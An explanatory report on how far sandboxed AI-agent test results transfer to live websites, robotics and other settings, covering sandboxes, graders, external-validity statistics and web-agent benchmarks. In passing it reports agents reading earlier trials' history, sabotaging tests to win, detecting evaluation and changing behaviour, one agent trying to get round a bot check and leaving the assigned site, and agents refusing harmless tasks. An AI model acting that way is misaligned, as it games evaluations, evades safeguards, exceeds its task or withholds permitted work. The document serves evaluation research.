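# How far results from sandboxed AI experiments hold on open networks, in robotics, in finance and in other untested domains

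## What a sandboxed experiment is and what it leaves out

Most experiments on AI systems that act on their own take place in closed copies of real settings. A researcher gives the system a broken program to repair on a sealed computer, or puts it in front of a copied shopping site or inside a simulated office network, and a scoring program judges the result. People usually want conclusions about the *target setting*, such as the live web, a factory floor or a stock market. A result *transfers* if it holds there as well as in the copy. Transfer can fail for ordinary reasons, most of them visible in how researchers build the experiments.

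### Agents, harnesses and sandboxes

The system under test is usually an *agent*, a language model that takes actions through tools over many steps. The model writes a command, such as one to list the files in a folder. Software runs the command and returns the output, and the model writes the next command. This loop continues until the model submits its work or uses up its budget. The software around the model, called the *harness*, gives it tools, instructions and some form of memory.

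A test score depends on the model, the harness and, in part, the grader. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes testing the company's model Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, a set of tasks in which agents reproduce published research. The model first scored 42%, but a researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness nobody could reproduce exactly. After repairs, and with a less restrictive harness, the score was 95%. Anthropic gives one figure for all the changes, so the harness's share of the gain is unknown, but none of it came from a better model. No settled standard governs such choices. The US standards agency NIST described consistent practices as only beginning to emerge in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments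 that ran to March 2026.

A *sandbox* is a closed, monitored environment in which an AI agent can act without reaching the outside world. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes a design from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The model stays outside the sandbox. When it issues a command, the institute's testing framework, Inspect, runs the command inside the sandbox and returns the output. The institute classifies isolation along three axes: which tools the model gets, how well the sandbox protects the host computer, and what the agent can reach over a network.

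Network isolation is easy to get wrong. According to *Sandboxing*, a page in UK AISI's manual for the Inspect framework, Inspect turns off network access in any configuration it generates itself. If a researcher supplies a custom configuration instead, the underlying container software allows outbound internet access by default. A web-search tool can reach the internet under either configuration because it runs outside the container.

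*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) uses "sandbox" more broadly, to include supervised real-world trials that have a boundary, monitoring and a way to intervene. The narrower sense is more useful for asking whether results transfer, because it separates the copy of an environment from the real one.

### One experiment from start to finish

SWE-bench is a widely used set of coding tasks taken from real bug reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) compares harnesses on such tasks and follows the usual routine. For each task, the researchers start a container, an isolated environment that behaves much like a small separate computer, and reset the project's code to its state before the repair. They block all network access except the connection to the model. Every run begins with the same prompt, which describes the problem, gives the location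 of the code, and forbids network access and changes to the test files.

The agent then reads files, edits them and runs programs until it submits a repair or hits a limit. Limits vary widely. A configuration in *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (2026) allows 100 calls to the model per task and caps spending. *CRJudgeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI can spot invalid code reviews, gives each task 900 seconds and checks the clock between steps.

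Once the agent stops, a script extracts the lines it changed. *RRSI* (2026), a study of agents that improve their own harnesses, describes the grading rule for one version of SWE-bench. The grader applies the changes to the original snapshot and runs the tests. A task counts as solved only if the tests that failed because of the bug now pass and the tests that passed before still do. The score is the share of tasks solved.

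Finally, a sandbox can be reset. On another set of tasks, *RRSI* tears down and rebuilds the containers between the runs it compares, so that nothing carries over. Carryover can give a model an unfair advantage, as Anthropic observed in some internal tests when Claude read the version history left by earlier trials.

### Why researchers work this way

On a closed network, an agent "can't fetch answers or cause harm", according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training agents by trial and error. UK AISI's primary current concern is accidental damage to infrastructure, although it also runs tests in which the agent's task is to escape the sandbox. A closed network isn't enough, because agents with free use of a command line try dangerous commands. *What Broke & Why* therefore recommends filtering commands as well, partly to stop an agent from "winning" by sabotaging the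 tests.

The sandbox blocks internet access because the real fixes for many of these bugs are public, and an agent that looked them up could get an inflated score. But programmers look things up all day, so the sandbox deliberately leaves out a resource that the agent would normally have at work.

Sandboxed experiments are also repeatable. If every trial starts from the same state, a researcher can run it many times and separate skill from luck. In Anthropic's worked example, an agent that succeeds in 75% of single trials succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³), which is a serious problem if customers will use it. A company can also quickly run thousands of tasks after every change to its software without involving any users, whereas a comparison on live traffic takes days or weeks.

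Finally, the researcher knows what counts as success. In *E2E-SWE* (2026), where agents build a whole program from a written specification, each task comes with a reference solution and a hidden set of tests. Problems without an answer key can also go into a sandbox if the field has an agreed measure of quality. In *Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems*, Avanesyan, Boldyrev and colleagues (2026) took twelve problems from particle physics, astrophysics and neuroscience and ran two programs of their own on each, one without any domain knowledge and one that reproduces a published expert method. Agents worked offline with limits on time, text and messages, and a grader outside the sandbox scored them on data the agents had never seen. On seven of the twelve problems, at least one of eight models beat the expert program on average. This result covers the analysis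 of prepared data, since the test did not include collecting the data or deciding that the problem was worth working on.

### Why code, questions and websites dominate

A task suits this routine if it is digital, software can quickly restore its starting state, and a machine can grade the outcome. Negotiating a lease meets none of these conditions. Code fits very well because the grader only has to run it. For a factual question, the grader can compare the response with a known answer. On a copied shopping site, it can check the database for the order instead of relying on the agent's claim.

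Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, measured how unevenly agent tasks cover different kinds of work. They collected 43 sets of agent tasks, 72,342 tasks in all, and had a language model assign a large sample to the job categories of the US labour market. The tasks are heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which employs 7.6% of US workers. They estimate that 88% of management work is digital, yet management accounts for 1.4% of the examples. For legal work the figures are 70% and 0.3%, and for architecture and engineering they are 71% and 0.7%.

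Wang and colleagues attribute this imbalance to researchers favouring work with clear instructions and results that are easy to check. They infer this from the pattern itself, which could also arise because programmers write the tests and choose work they know. Either way, most of what anyone has learned about agents in sandboxes comes from a narrow range of human work.

### Four differences from the target setting

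Even inside that strip, a sandbox differs from the real setting, first because it leaves out some situations. Singh and colleagues give the example of a robot's camera, which blurs when the robot moves. If a simulator supplies only clean images, a perfect score is no evidence of how the robot would handle blur. *Coverage* is the share of the target setting's situations that the sandbox contains in some form.

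Sandboxed environments also tend to be static. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, acknowledges in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that in its own tasks little changes unless the agent changes it, no other agents compete or cooperate, and a single mistake rarely ruins the attempt. In a replay of last year's trading, an agent can buy a million shares at the recorded price, but in a live market an order of that size may well push the price up before it is complete. Some sandboxes do respond to the agent, for instance by having a second language model play a customer, but that model may not behave as a real customer would.

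Success in a sandbox is also a proxy for success in real use. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5, working on a simulated airline desk, found a loophole in the booking policy that served the customer better than the expected answer, but the grader marked it as a failure. Grading can err in the agent's favour too, as when a software fix passes every test but the project's maintainers would reject it.

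The agent may also recognise that it is being tested. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for an international expert review, some models can distinguish evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour accordingly. A prompt that places the code in a folder called "testbed" and forbids changes to the test files is a fairly obvious sign of a test.

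METR compared the "messier" tasks in its suite, which have more of the features of real work, with the tidier ones. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on both. This is mildly reassuring about whether rates of improvement carry over to real work, but less so about whether levels of performance do. The comparison covers models up to early 2025, and it can't measure the effect of automatic grading because every task in the suite was graded automatically.

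### Direct tests and extrapolation

There are two ways to reach a conclusion about a target setting, and they can be combined. A *direct test* is a trial in the target setting or a supervised part of it. For example, a company might give a new agent to a fraction of its customers and compare their outcomes with those of the other customers. The conditions are real, but the trial is slow and its failures affect real people.

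*Model-based extrapolation* predicts a result from results elsewhere, using a statistical model or a simulator. In METR's best-known work of this kind, its researchers took 11 models released between 2019 and 2025 and estimated the length of task each completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. This length had doubled about every seven months. They then extended the curve to software tasks of one working month (167 hours) and got an 80% interval of mid-2028 to mid-2030 for the release of a model that can do them. METR has since measured faster growth, so the dates are outdated, but the caveat about them still applies. The interval reflects noise in the tasks, runs and models. It leaves out future changes in the trend and the possibility that the tasks are unlike real work, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes most of the uncertainty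 to those two factors.

Researchers can combine the two approaches by running many cases in the sandbox and a few in the target setting, then using the target results to decide how far to trust the sandbox results. SIMPLER, a protocol for robot arms that Singh and colleagues describe, pairs tasks in a simulator with the same tasks on a real robot and checks whether both rank the competing control programs in the same order. Agreement is a reason to trust the simulator's rankings on similar tasks, but it doesn't show that the arm can safely work next to people.

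METR ran a similar but very small test on five real issues from its own code. Maintainers graded the agents' repairs by hand, as they would a colleague's. The results were compatible with the curve only if METR measured each task's length by the time outside contractors needed, which was 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers took. Five issues are too few to confirm a trend, but they indicate that the curve probably measures how long a task would take a competent newcomer to the project, rather than someone who knows it well.

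### From benchmark to live monitoring

Several stages lie between a fixed set of test questions and full deployment. Singh and colleagues, who mainly have robots, vehicles and industrial controllers in mind, order these stages by the assumption that each one relaxes.

| Stage | Assumption that it relaxes | What it can reveal | New risk or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline benchmark | None: inputs and scoring are fixed | Error rates | Effects of the system's own actions stay untested |
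| Simulation | Inputs stay the same whatever the system does | Behaviour over a whole sequence of actions | Errors in the model of the world |
| Real software in a simulated world | A stand-in behaves like the deployed software | Faults where programs connect | Leakage onto real networks |
| Real hardware, partly simulated world | Devices respond as the model predicts | Timing and response to faults | Physical damage |
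| Supervised field trial | The modelled surroundings match the real ones | Incidents and human interventions | Direct harm, loss of privacy |
| Continuous monitoring | Conditions stay as they were at launch | Drift over time | Lasting exposure of data, reliance on prompt repairs |

A warehouse robot with an arm illustrates the middle rows. At the software stage, the company runs the control program it will ship in a simulated warehouse, and a delayed message corrupts some simulated data. At the hardware stage, a real gripper closes on a real load inside a guarded cell, while the rest of the warehouse is still simulated. The same delayed message can now move a powered arm, so the cell needs an emergency stop that works independently of the control program. A coding agent has no gripper, so it can go straight from the software stage to a supervised trial.

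Later stages don't replace the earlier ones. A field trial can't recover a software timing fault that nobody logged, and simulations can't establish how fast a physical relay opens, however often they are repeated. Singh and colleagues therefore treat any claim about deployment as no stronger than the weakest evidence it needs.

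## What must be true for a sandbox result to hold elsewhere

Social scientists and medical researchers had to ask whether results hold outside the experiment long before anyone tested AI agents. They call this *external validity*. *Experiments and Generalized Causal Inference* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002) defines it as whether a cause-and-effect relationship holds over variations in people, settings, treatments and outcomes. Its example is Head Start, a US preschool programme. Suppose an experiment in Memphis in the 1980s measured the programme's effect on the reading scores of poor African American children, and we want to know whether a partly similar programme would do as much for the mathematics scores of poor Hispanic children in Dallas tomorrow. The Dallas case differs in its children, city, programme, test and year but is no broader than the Memphis one, so a larger study in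 Memphis wouldn't settle the question.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) asks researchers to state the users, tasks, organisations and AI versions for which they expect a finding to hold, and what further evidence would support extending it. These details would help a company that has a score for last year's model on copied websites and wants to know how this year's model will do with its own customers.

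The cleanest way to generalize a result is to draw cases at random from the target population, because the result then holds for that population, within sampling error. But in many settings people refuse to take part in experiments, and nobody has a complete list of possible treatments to sample from. According to Shadish and colleagues, scientists mostly reason informally instead. They look for similarities between the study and the target, set aside features that make no difference, and look for boundaries at which the result stops holding. They interpolate between the values they tested or, at greater risk, extrapolate beyond them. They also try to find out why an effect occurs so they can check whether the same mechanism operates elsewhere.

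Shadish and colleagues suspect that most experimental work relies on surface similarity, which they consider the weakest of these methods. A copied shopping site can look exactly like the original, but if an agent succeeds on the copy because the pages never change, the resemblance gives no reason to expect success on a live site that changes every week.

A result can also be right about the experiment and still mislead when applied more widely. Tennessee and California introduced smaller school classes statewide, partly because research had found benefits. The policy required many new teachers and classrooms when both were scarce. Some of the new teachers may have been less qualified than those in the experiment, and some classes met in trailers or dilapidated buildings. But Shadish and colleagues treat the size of any resulting loss of benefit as an empirical question, and cite evidence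 that laboratory results sometimes hold up well in the field.

### Reweighting by type of case

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complained that writing on the subject mostly listed "threats", or accounts of what might go wrong, and rarely gave conditions under which a transfer is justified. They thought this was partly because researchers look prudent when they list threats but invite attack when they state assumptions. A list of differences between a sandbox and a live site, however long, doesn't show which results will still hold on the live site.

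Their own approach, *transportability*, starts from the assumptions. Suppose a trial in Los Angeles measures the effect of a treatment in each age group, and New Yorkers are older on average. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, the overall effect in New York is the average of the age-specific effects, weighted by New York's age distribution. The trial doesn't have to be repeated in New York, because a count of residents by age is enough.

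For an agent, the treatment is giving it a case, the outcome is success, and types of case take the place of age groups:

$$\text{target success} = \sum_{\text{types}} (\text{success on the type in the sandbox}) \times (\text{share of the type in the target})$$

Suppose an agent succeeds on 95% of easy cases and 40% of hard ones. In a sandbox where 80% of cases are easy, it scores 84% (0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 40). If only 30% of cases in the target setting are easy and the agent's success rate on each kind stays the same, it scores 56.5% there (0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 40). Used as a forecast, the sandbox score would be 27.5 points too high.

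The formula is valid only if the agent's success rate on each type is the same in both settings and every type in the target occurs in the sandbox. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) notes that the link between an AI evaluation and real use can break when the inputs change or when the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes. Reweighting corrects for a new mix of inputs. But if the relationship has changed, so that the agent now fails on cases of a type it used to handle, the reweighted result will look precise but be wrong.

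Even where both conditions hold, published scores rarely use such weights. HELM tests language models on many scenarios, and *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) objects that a uniform average over them rarely matches actual use. It proposes also publishing a score weighted by the mix of tasks in deployment, for a few standard environments. Calculating that score requires results for each type of task and data on how often users bring each type, but an outside researcher often has only the results.

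Reweighting also becomes fragile when the sandbox's task mix is far from the target's. If only ten of a sandbox's 1,000 tasks are of a type that makes up half of the target, half of the estimate rests on those ten tasks, and a single lucky success raises it by five percentage points. *Subgroup Identification and Individualized Treatment Policies* (2026) likewise warns that reweighting in medical trials needs reliable information about the target population and remains sensitive to extreme weights.

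Smoothing the weights given to logged responses doesn't necessarily improve predictions about a new system. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested ways to predict how some versions of a language-model system would perform, using logged responses from another version. The method gives more weight to responses that the new version would have been likely to produce. In one case, a few responses carried nearly all the weight, so the effective sample size was only 0.6% of the nominal size. Smoothing the weights raised this figure to 95%, but the method ranked the versions no better than before. This was partly because the estimates of each response's likelihood were unreliable. The logged version had also rarely produced responses typical of the other versions, and reweighting can't make up for that missing data.

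### When a type hides a difference

Whether success is equal within each type depends on how researchers define the types. Pearl and Bareinboim show this by changing one detail of their example. Suppose the researchers didn't record age and instead sorted people by language proficiency, which correlates with age but doesn't influence the treatment's effect. If New Yorkers acquire language skills younger, a New Yorker at a given level of proficiency is probably younger than someone at the same level in Los Angeles. Since age determines how people respond to the treatment, the effect measured at each level of proficiency in one city doesn't hold in the other.

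The same thing can happen with an agent that answers support requests. Suppose researchers sort requests by length, and 90% of the short requests in the sandbox are easy. If the agent again succeeds on 95% of easy cases and 40% of hard ones, it scores 89.5% on short requests. If real customers write tersely even about hard problems, so that only half of their short requests are easy, success on short requests falls to 67.5%, but the formula would still use the sandbox figure of 89.5%.

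More data of the same kind wouldn't reveal the mistake. In the two-city example, a difference in language proficiency could mean that New York's population has a different age distribution, or that its people acquire the skill at a different age. Both explanations fit the recorded data, but they require different formulas. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that justifying a transfer requires knowing what causes a difference, as well as having statistics about it. They record this knowledge in a diagram that marks each mechanism that might differ between the two populations. Unmarked mechanisms are assumed to be the same in both, and each of these assumptions can be challenged. If every mechanism might differ, nothing learned in one population applies to the other.

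The shares of each type can also depend on the agent. Pearl and Bareinboim consider a drug that affects a disease by altering a biological marker. The right weights are then the shares of the target population at each marker level when people take the drug. Likewise, a customer-service agent that gives confusing answers will receive more angry follow-up messages than the staff it replaces, so records of the staff's conversations give the wrong weights. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* says that future conversations can't be predicted from past ones alone, because users react to the model, the interface and the way their work is organised.

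A small sample from the target can test whether success within types carries over. Roboticists' paired tests can do this. *Causal Judge Evaluation* describes a version for language models, in which a calibration learned on one system converts cheap automatic scores into estimates of more trustworthy ratings. The researchers check these estimates against some of the trustworthy ratings for another system before reusing the calibration there. The calibration failed for a system labelled "Unhelpful", with an average error of 0.31. When a calibration fails, their rule is to recalibrate on ratings from the new system or rely on those ratings alone.

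### Cases that the sandbox doesn't contain

If the sandbox lacks some types of case altogether, the formula has no success rate to use for them. Suppose the sandbox covers 60% of the target's cases and the agent succeeds on 90% of these. The covered cases then contribute 54 percentage points to the target success rate (0.6 × 90). The agent might fail on all of the remaining 40% or succeed on all of them, so the total could be anywhere from 54% to 94%. Nothing in the data favours either end of that range, and more runs in the same sandbox wouldn't narrow it.

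Statisticians call this situation *partial identification*. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) shows that, in general, the range is as wide as the share of cases whose outcome is missing, here 40 points. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) derives the same kind of range for a new decision rule when past records contain no examples of some choices the rule would make.

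A single figure requires an assumption about the missing cases. Anyone who quotes a benchmark score as a forecast implicitly assumes that the agent does as well on those cases as on the covered ones, which would make target success 90%. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* warns that such an assumption can greatly reduce credibility. It's particularly doubtful for sandboxes, because researchers tend to leave out situations that are difficult to copy or grade, and there's no reason to expect those to be typical.

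Weaker assumptions narrow the range without reducing it to a single figure. If the agent does no better on the missing cases than on the covered ones, target success lies between 54% and 90%. If it also succeeds on at least half of the missing cases, the lower end rises to 74%. Capability trends and scores on other tests can inform these assumptions but can't replace them. The trade-off is that stronger assumptions make the inference less credible, a general principle that *Model-Agnostic Covariate-Assisted Inference on Partially Identified Causal Effects* (2023) quotes from the economist Charles Manski.

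Testing the agent on some of the missing cases can narrow the range. Suppose a company draws 100 of them at random and the agent succeeds on 50. Its success rate on all the missing cases is then probably between 40% and 60%. If the 90% on the covered cases is accurate, this puts target success between about 70% and 78%, a range of eight points instead of 40. The company could also give the uncovered cases to a person, so that the agent handles only the kinds of cases the sandbox covered. *Subgroup Identification and Individualized Treatment Policies* similarly recommends that if conditions have changed and researchers can't retrain their medical model, doctors should use it only for the kinds of patients on whom the trial evidence is strong.

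All of this assumes that somebody knows what the target contains, which is often untrue. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compared two public sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On a numerical measure of difference between texts, the two test sets were about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as from the real queries (0.014 to 0.020). The difference from real queries is expected, since most people don't ask chatbots for anything harmful. A comparison with real attackers' requests would be more useful, but these figures don't provide one. Still, if two tests of roughly the same danger differ this much, there's little reason to think that either is a fair sample of it.

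### What direct evidence costs

Researchers can calculate in advance how many trials they need to test directly for a rare failure. If each trial fails with probability *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) uses this formula to find the highest failure rate compatible with seeing no failures. At 95% confidence, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is 0.99% for 300 trials. If the true rate were 1%, 300 trials without a failure would happen slightly less than 5% of the time.

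Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a simple rule to surgeons. If a complication has not occurred in *n* operations, and *n* is more than 30, its probability is at most about 3/*n*. Showing that a failure rate is below one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below one in ten thousand takes about 30,000. If one trial fails, showing a rate below 1% takes about 475 trials instead of 300.

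Ruling out a common failure takes far fewer tests than ruling out a rare one. Cisplatin, a cancer drug, causes irreversible hearing loss in up to 31% of patients at one dose. Carter and Woolson calculate that if seven patients also receive a protective treatment and none loses hearing, doctors can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate with that treatment is below 31%. They warn that seeing no harm in a small study doesn't show that a treatment is harmless.

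The calculation multiplies the same probability 300 times, which is valid only if the trials are independent. Suppose a company runs ten different tasks 30 times each, and the task alone determines whether the agent fails. It has 300 results but only ten independent trials, so the limit is 26% instead of 1%. Running every trial under the same conditions can also hide failures. If a system fails every case on one day in twenty, its failure rate is 5%, but a company that runs all 300 trials on a single day has a 95% chance of seeing no failures. Trials therefore need to vary in anything that could make them fail together, such as the task, day, site or software version.

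The company also has to notice the failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who review medical studies, advises asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm and how long it followed the patients before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. If a monitoring system catches only half of an agent's failures, 300 trials with none detected put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 2%. The trials also have to come from the target setting, because 300 clean runs in a sandbox put a limit only on the failure rate in that sandbox. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* argues that running more trials doesn't fix a test whose cases are unrepresentative.

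### Capping a claim at its weakest evidence

The numbers these formulas need are often unknown, such as the share of possible attacks on a water plant that a test contains. The weakest-link rule of Singh and colleagues uses grades instead. They distinguish fifteen kinds of evidence, including timing, network realism and containment, and grade each as strong, moderate, weak or absent. Unclear evidence counts as absent. For a given claim, they select the kinds of evidence whose failure would by itself defeat the argument, and the claim can be rated no higher than the lowest grade among them.

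One of their examples is a detector of attacks on industrial controls, tested on SWaT, a physical water-treatment testbed with real controllers and instruments. The testbed gives strong evidence on monitoring, containment and network behaviour. But the plant the detector is meant to protect may have a different layout and offer attackers different ways in, so the evidence that the attacks are representative and that the results transfer to another plant is weak. The claim that the detector protects the target plant can therefore be rated no higher than weak, even if the detector caught every attack on the testbed.

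The safety claim for their web agent gets a lower grade. The agent is tested on WebArena, a set of self-hosted websites, and in ToolSandbox, where its tool calls have lasting effects within the test. Monitoring and reproducibility are graded strong because the logs are complete and the task versions are fixed. But to claim that the agent is safe with real accounts, a company also needs evidence that permission controls would keep it within its authority there. There is none, so the claim is capped at "absent". The tests also leave out irreversible actions and web pages with hidden instructions to the agent. Adding these would improve two weak grades, but the claim would still be capped at "absent" because the evidence on permissions would still be missing.

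Singh and colleagues assigned these grades themselves, using their own judgement and written criteria. They avoid numerical scores because those would suggest a precision the evidence seldom has. In the web example, the result is the same whether monitoring is graded strong or moderate, so critics can concentrate on the permissions. Choosing which evidence is necessary matters more, since a company could improve its result by declaring an awkward requirement irrelevant. Singh and colleagues require a reason for each choice, based on the hazards and the applicable standards, and forbid dropping a requirement merely because its grade is inconvenient. That makes a bad choice easier to spot, though two honest experts could still choose differently.

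Taking the lowest of many uncertain grades also biases the verdict downward, even when the criteria are careful. Suppose ten kinds of evidence are all strong, and a grader has a 10% chance of underrating each one. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one grade is too low is 65%, and one is enough to lower the cap. A longer list of requirements therefore tends to produce a harsher verdict, even on a system with excellent evidence. This is a good reason to have a second person check the lowest grade before anyone acts on it.

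Singh and colleagues keep the full set of grades alongside the cap, so strong evidence isn't lost and can still support a narrower claim. The SWaT results may be good evidence of how the detector behaves on that testbed against the recorded attacks, and the web results may be good evidence of how well the agent completes tasks with sandboxed tools. A low cap is not an estimate of danger, because a detector with weak evidence behind it might work perfectly in the target plant.

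The cap makes sense when every piece of evidence is necessary, as permission controls are for an agent with access to a bank account. It should not apply to pieces of evidence that can substitute for each other. If a detector worked at three quite different water plants, each result alone would be weak evidence that it would work at a fourth, but together they would be considerably stronger, and the transfer grade should reflect all three. A safeguard can also change which evidence is necessary. If the bank refuses any payment above a small limit, the claim that the agent can't make a large payment depends on the bank's control rather than the agent's judgement, so that control needs its own test.

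## Websites and code: from copied sites and automatic graders to live sites and real projects

Singh and colleagues graded a web agent in two test environments. One of them, WebArena, consists of five websites that researchers host on their own machines. An agent gets one of 812 tasks, and a script checks the result, for example by looking at the address and contents of the final page. Because the sites are private, an agent can place orders without triggering real deliveries. Researchers have built more sandboxed tests for websites and code than for almost any other kind of work, so sandbox results should be most likely to carry over to real use in these two areas.

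### Agents on live websites

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, tested six agents on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 popular live websites. Most of the tasks involve finding something rather than buying or submitting something. At least two people judged every run from its screenshots and actions, and a third settled disagreements. OpenAI's Operator succeeded on 61.3% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 on 56.3%. The other four agents succeeded on 28% to 31%.

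Developers had reported success rates of around 90% on WebVoyager, an earlier set of 643 tasks on 15 sites. WebVoyager also uses live sites, so a move from copied to live sites can't explain the drop. Xue and colleagues attribute much of it to WebVoyager's easy tasks and lenient grader. They built a crude agent that typed a query into Google and opened one of the results. It solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks but only 22% of a sample of their own tasks. WebVoyager's automatic grader, a language model, relied partly on the agent's closing message and often accepted false claims in it.

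Automatic graders can also be too harsh. Xue and colleagues cite a comparison on a sample of WebArena runs in which human graders passed 55.1% of Claude 3.7's attempts, while WebArena's scripts passed 30.8%. The human graders' figure is close to Claude 3.7's 56.3% on live sites, whereas the scripts' figure would make the live web look much easier than the copied sites. The tasks and harnesses differ, so the close match may be a coincidence, but changing the grader is enough to create or remove a gap of about 25 points.

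*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can complete 153 everyday tasks on 144 live platforms, including purchases, bookings and job applications. A person first completes each task and identifies the network request that would make it final, such as the one that submits an order. When an agent later sends that request, a browser extension records its contents and blocks it, but everything before that happens on the real site. A language model then compares the agent's run with the person's and decides whether the agent passes.

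Eight models attempted the tasks in the same harness, OpenClaw. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best and passed a third of them (33.3%), while Qwen 3.5 passed 26.1% and GLM-5 passed 24.2%. On 68 of the 153 tasks, all eight models failed. Human reviewers gave Sonnet 4.6 a similar score, 34.6%, so an overly strict grader can't explain its low result.

### What stops them

Zhang and colleagues read the logs of 26 failed runs by Sonnet 4.6 and labelled each with one or more causes. The sample is small and covers a single model, but the labels help distinguish ordinary mistakes from problems that a copied site would hide.

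Bot checks, which sites use to keep automated visitors out, stopped eight of the runs, and another five got stuck at a login or sign-up page. An agent can therefore fail at a task it could otherwise complete. In one run, the model GLM-5 recognised a bot check on the property site Zillow, tried several ways around it, and then moved to another rental site, although the task was to apply through Zillow. Xue and colleagues had excluded sites with strong bot protection from their test, so even a perfect score on it would be little evidence of how agents perform on those sites.

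Seven runs ended shortly before the final submission. Most of the eight models often reached the confirmation step without sending the request, which Zhang and colleagues describe as hesitation. Some agents did refuse harmless tasks that had real consequences. But in one example from Zhang and colleagues, the agent had filled a shopping cart and was halfway through typing the street address when the run ended. A fault in the test harness could explain this just as well as reluctance to spend someone's money, and the two problems need different fixes.

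Changing pages were a smaller problem in this sample. Three runs got stuck in loops on pages that kept changing, and one of them took 1,204 actions on Airbnb before time ran out. Changes to websites are a bigger problem for the tests themselves. When Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a 2023 collection based on recorded pages, 47% were no longer possible or had an outdated reference solution. A copied site avoids this problem because it doesn't change, but after a few years it may represent a site that no longer exists.

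Of the remaining six labels, four were for choosing the wrong product and two were for inventing details such as a phone number. An agent could make these mistakes just as easily on a copied site.

Harnesses also affect scores. GPT-5.4 scored only 6.5% on ClawBench, but in at least half of its runs it sent no requests to any website, so the score is very weak evidence of how well it can use a live site.

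ClawBench isn't quite the real setting either. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks that require a real payment that can't be safely blocked, a code sent to a phone, or several irreversible steps in a row. About 215 of the 1,224 runs passed, but the blocking system caught a final request in only 111. So at least 100 passes must have come under a rule that allows a pass when the agent completes every earlier step and something then stops it at an accepted end point. Some of those agents might have failed at the last step if they had been able to take it.

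### Whether the gap has narrowed

Reported scores on Online-Mind2Web have risen steeply since early 2025, when the best was 61.3%. Steel.dev's *Browser Agent Leaderboards*, a tracker run by a company in the browser-agent business, lists 97.0% for the agent Browser Use Cloud, 93.0% for GPT-5.4 and 90.5% for a system built on Claude Opus 4.6.

These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the tracker collects scores from different developers who used different graders and harnesses. Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web* page lists Claude 4.0 at 61.0% with human graders and 47.7% with the automatic judge that Xue and colleagues designed. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a Princeton-led comparison of agents, reports 40.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 in one harness and 36.7% in another. So the reported score for one generation of models can vary by more than 20 points. A rise from 61% to over 90% is larger,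 and some of it is almost certainly real progress. An independent check would show how much, but the Princeton group has paused adding new models, according to its *Online Mind2Web* page.

Scores on ClawBench have not risen comparably. Steel.dev still lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the top scorer, at 33.3%, although it lists newer models such as Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on other tests. Perhaps nobody has submitted a newer model's results. The gap has probably shrunk a great deal since early 2025 for looking things up on sites that admit agents, but the published scores can't show whether it has shrunk for ordering, booking and applying.

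GPT-5.4 scored 93.0% on one live test and 6.5% on the other, so two live tests can differ far more than a copy and its original plausibly would. Sandboxed tasks can also be hard. Claude Mythos 5 leads HealthAdminBench, a set of hospital paperwork tasks in simulated software, with only 51.9%. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the live web. That would require a paired test, in which the same agent does the same tasks on a copied site and on the original, with the same grader.

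### A synthetic web behind real addresses

Google has tried to make the copy more realistic instead. Its Chrome browser has a feature called auto browse, in which an agent clicks and types for the user. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes a synthetic web of thousands of simulated sites for testing this feature.

1. The agent gets a request that names a site but gives no address, such as one to download a podcast episode from the user's YouTube account. It works out that it needs youtube.com and opens the real address.
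2. The browser runs inside a sandbox, which captures the connection before it can reach the internet and passes it to a local program called a proxy.
3. Chrome would normally block this, because criminals use the same trick to impersonate websites. The proxy therefore creates a security certificate for each site on the spot, and Google's engineers have set up the sandboxed browser to trust these certificates.
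4. The proxy returns a generated version of the site. A person has specified what users should be able to do there. One AI agent has turned this into a detailed plan, another has written the code, and several critics have clicked through the pages and reported faults until the site worked.
5. The site keeps track of what the agent does, so an item in the shopping cart is still there at checkout. Every new run begins from the same clean state.

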